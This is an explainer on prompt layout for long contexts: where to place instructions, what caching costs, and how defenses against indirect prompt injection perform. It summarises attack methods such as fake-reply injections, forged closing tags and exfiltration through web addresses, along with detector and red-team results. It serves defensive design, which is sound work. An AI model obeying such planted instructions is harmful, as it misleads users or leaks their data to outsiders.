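Companies publish different advice on where to put instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the current Claude models, recommends putting long documents (above about 20,000 tokens) near the top of the prompt, with the question, instructions and examples below them. It also suggests asking the model to quote the relevant passages before it does the task, which puts the quotes close to the answer wherever the originals were.

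Google recommends a similar order for Gemini 3, with the source material first and the main task after it. Prohibitions, format rules and length limits go last, because the model may drop them if they appear too early.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* recommends putting the instructions both before and after a long context. OpenAI found that instructions given only once worked better before the context than after it, whereas the other two companies advise putting them after.

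Each company could be right about its own models, but none gives detailed results with its advice. Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its guide that putting the question at the end could improve quality by up to 30 percent, but this is a best-case figure, and the current passage no longer includes it. Anthropic's older tests with Claude 2 were indirect evidence at best. Better prompting raised accuracy from 93.9 to 96.1 percent, but Anthropic credits worked examples and a scratchpad for the best results, not the position of the instructions.

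Repeating the task has the most support from published experiments. It helped all six models that Hankache and colleagues tested, and repeating the key helped the models that Liu and colleagues tested look up random identifiers. The model can use an early copy while it reads the documents, and a late copy is close to the answer.

Google's more specific advice about prohibitions has weaker support, since Elder and colleagues found no consistent effect of order within a list of instructions. For a task that involves many parts of a long document, dividing the document may work better than looking for one good position for the instructions, because Li, Xu and colleagues found that instructions worked best near the text they concerned.

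### What a different order costs

Order also affects the price of a request, because prompt caching (a server's reuse of its earlier work) stops at the first token that has changed.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price to save a token for at least 30 minutes and 0.05 times to reuse it. Suppose ten people ask different 50-token questions about the same 20,000-token handbook within that time. In units of one ordinary input token:

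- handbook first: 1.25 × 20,000 + 9 × 0.05 × 20,000 + 10 × 50 = 34,500
- question first: 10 × 20,050 = 200,500

Putting the question first, or at both ends, costs nearly six times as much as putting it only at the end, because the question changes with each request and the text after it can't be reused. For a shared handbook, the question should therefore go only at the end. If the documents come from a new search each time, there is little to reuse after the fixed rules, so an early copy of the question adds almost no cost.

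A software update can change a rule's position in the context window even if no one edits the rule. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* explains that, from GPT-6.2 on, the Responses API (the interface through which programs call the model) puts the text of its `instructions` field after the rest of the input. Permanent rules kept in that field now come at the end, where the developer also pays full price for them on every request. OpenAI recommends moving these rules to a developer message at the start and keeping the field for guidance that applies to one request.

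### Restating the task after a web page

Documents from outsiders can also contain planted instructions that compete with the real one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, compared several defenses with the planted text at the start, middle or end of a document. They used 900 questions with documents and planted instructions for phishing, advertising and propaganda. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained a key phrase, such as the phishing address.

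The attacks used five wordings. The simplest states the new instruction. In another, the "fake reply", the attacker first answers the user's question, so that the original task seems finished, and then adds a new instruction. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. The first three columns are plain averages over the five wordings.

| Defense | Start | Middle | End | Fake reply at the end |
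|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 47.8 | 77.4 | 85.4 |
| Warning before the document | 9.3 | 37.9 | 65.7 | 73.7 |
| Task restated after the document | 8.6 | 14.5 | 19.2 | 18.3 |
| Training on simple attacks | 1.0 | 12.2 | 35.0 | 86.2 |
| Detector, then removal of flagged sentences | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 14.9 |

(The caption of the original table swaps the names of the warning and the restatement. These figures follow the labels on the rows.)

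The second and third rows are the most informative about position. Both defenses repeat the user's question, but the warning comes before the document and the restatement comes after it. They work about equally well against instructions at the start of the document. Against instructions at the end, the restatement lowers their success rate by 58 points and the warning by only 12. The defenses also differ in wording, so position may not explain the whole gap, but the result is good evidence for putting a trusted message after the untrusted text.

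The restatement also barely changed accuracy on clean documents. Llama-3.1-8B answered 80.3 percent of the questions correctly with it and 80.1 percent without it. But it is only a partial defense. When the fake reply was at the end of the document, Qwen2-7B still followed it in 54.1 percent of cases, down from 96.4 percent.

For the fourth row, the researchers trained the model to resist the simplest wording. It then obeyed that wording at the end of a document in only 0.1 percent of cases, but it obeyed the fake reply in 86.2 percent, slightly more than without the training. An attacker could still succeed by switching to the fake reply, and a developer who tested only the simplest wording would miss this.

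### Detectors trained on one position

The last defense in the table depends on a small model that classifies text as clean or tampered with. Chen and colleagues trained such detectors on documents with the planted text only at the start, only in the middle or only at the end. Each detector did well on the position it was trained on and much worse on the others, apparently because it had learned the planted text's position as well as its content. Detectors trained on the middle did better on other positions than those trained on either end, but still not well enough to rely on.

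The researchers therefore trained the detector in the table on a mixture of documents. Of these, 40 percent were clean, 15 percent had the planted text at the start, 30 percent in the middle and 15 percent at the end. This detector caught at least 92 percent of attacks at every position and with every wording, although its training documents used only the simplest wording. Results for Prompt-Guard, a ready-made detector from Meta, varied much more with position. It caught the fake reply in 39.6 percent of documents when the reply was at the start, 86.0 percent in the middle and 70.9 percent at the end.

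False alarms are the main drawback. The trained detector flagged no clean documents from the collection it had trained on, but 12.4 percent of those from another collection. If one web page in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, a detector with that rate would flag about 124 clean pages along with it. Discarding every flagged page would lose a lot of good evidence. Chen and colleagues instead split each flagged document into sentences and removed only the suspicious ones, which left accuracy on clean documents almost unchanged, at 80.0 percent.

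The position of planted text can also affect how often it is removed. In another method, a model copies out the planted text so that software can delete it. This method removed 97.7 percent of fake replies at the end but only 42.3 percent of those in the middle.

### Labels and trusted channels

Developers can also mark where outside text begins and ends. Anthropic recommends wrapping each document in tags that include its source. It also suggests telling the model what kind of text a tool has returned, such as an email from an unknown sender. The system prompt should then state that such content must never override the user's request, according to the same guidance.

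Tags alone are a weak barrier, since an outsider can write a closing tag followed by something that looks like a new instruction. The software should remove or rewrite tags inside the page before adding its own. Chen and colleagues did not test marking separately, so their results don't show how much it helps. Developers should also check for side effects, because clear boundaries between documents may strengthen the attention basin, the model's preference for the first and last documents.

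The role of a message gives the model another clue to who wrote the text. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* advises developers to send a file only as a tool result if the user wouldn't expect Claude to trust it. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 obeyed planted text far more often when it was in the user's prompt or a tool's description than when it was in a file. Pasting a web page into the user's message, or copying part of it into a summary that the software labels as a system message, could likewise make the model more likely to obey instructions planted in the page.

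Removing planted text later is harder than keeping it out of these places. Anthropic warns that a developer who deletes it from the history must also delete the model's reasoning from that point on, presumably because the reasoning may repeat the planted text or build on it.

### Who has the last word

Trusted reminders work well at the end of the context, but so do planted instructions. In an agent, untrusted text often ends up there by default, because the last thing the model reads before its next action is usually a tool result.

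The developer's software can add text after a web page, and an outsider who controls the end of the page can't control that text. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes how a program can put a message with the developer's authority after a tool result. A reminder placed there appears late in the context and in a trusted role, whereas a rule in the system prompt has the trusted role but may be much further back.

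The reminder has to come after every tool result, or the next page will again be the last text in the context. It should also contain no text from the page. A reminder such as "continue with the task using *[page title]*" would let an outsider write part of a trusted message by choosing the title.

Reminders work with caching if the program only adds them to the end of the conversation. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes caching the unchanged start of the conversation and appending the new message after it. A 40-token reminder after each of 30 tool results adds 1,200 tokens to the history. Deleting old reminders would save space but change cached text that the server could otherwise reuse. With GPT-6.2, the program can put the reminder in the `instructions` field, which doesn't carry over to the next request.

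Restating the user's task helps only if the user is honest. If the user is the attacker, restating their request repeats the attack. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* distinguishes attacks by the user from attacks through material that the model reads for the user.

### A layout for an assistant that reads web pages

Suppose the pool assistant can now search the whole web as well as the city's pages. A resident again asks when the Marlow Road pool closes on Sunday. The evidence supports a layout like this:

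1. **Tool definitions and permanent rules**, in the system prompt. They tell the model to cite its sources, report disagreements between them and treat retrieved text as information only. They are the same for every resident, so the server can reuse its work on them.
2. **The resident's question**, in a user message.
3. **Up to five pages**, as tool results, each labeled with its address and whether the city published it. The software has already run a detector and removed flagged sentences. Outside pages come first and the city's timetable comes last.
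4. **A short system message** that restates the question and the rule about retrieved text. The software adds it after every set of results.

Putting the city's timetable last means ordering sources by publisher rather than by search rank. Search rank is a poor guide to trust, because if the highest-ranked page went last, an outsider who got a page to rank first would also get the best position for a planted instruction. Ordering by publisher gives that position to a source the city controls. However, the best evidence may sometimes be on an outside page, and nobody has tested whether ordering by publisher gives better answers.

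If the rules take 1,500 tokens, the pages 4,000, the question 50 and the reminder 40, the reminder adds about 1 percent to the input cost. A developer should still test the layout by planting text in several wordings at the start, middle and end of the pages, and compare the results with and without the reminder.

### What needs a limit on permissions

Low attack success rates tend to rise when an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a test called Agent Red Teaming succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Repetition alone could explain this increase, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1 percent each would succeed at least once 9.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Either way, the single-attempt rate understates the risk from a determined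 attacker. Anthropic concludes that defenses in the model can never be fully effective and should not be the only protection.

A limit on permissions, by contrast, holds even when the model obeys the planted text. The pool assistant has to read pages and the closure calendar, but it doesn't need permission to send email, edit the calendar or see residents' accounts. It also shouldn't be able to open arbitrary web addresses. If the model followed a planted instruction to open an address containing the resident's question, the request would send that question to the outsider's server. The program that runs the tools can refuse such requests without relying on the model, and can require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo.

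Suppose 1,000 residents ask questions that bring up a page with a planted instruction at its end. Going by the figures for Llama-3.1-8B, the model would still obey the instruction about 190 times with the task restated after the page. If the instruction is to recommend a private gym, about 190 residents see an advertisement. If it is to email the resident's personal details to a stranger, the outcome depends on whether the assistant can send email and has those details, which rearranging the context doesn't change.
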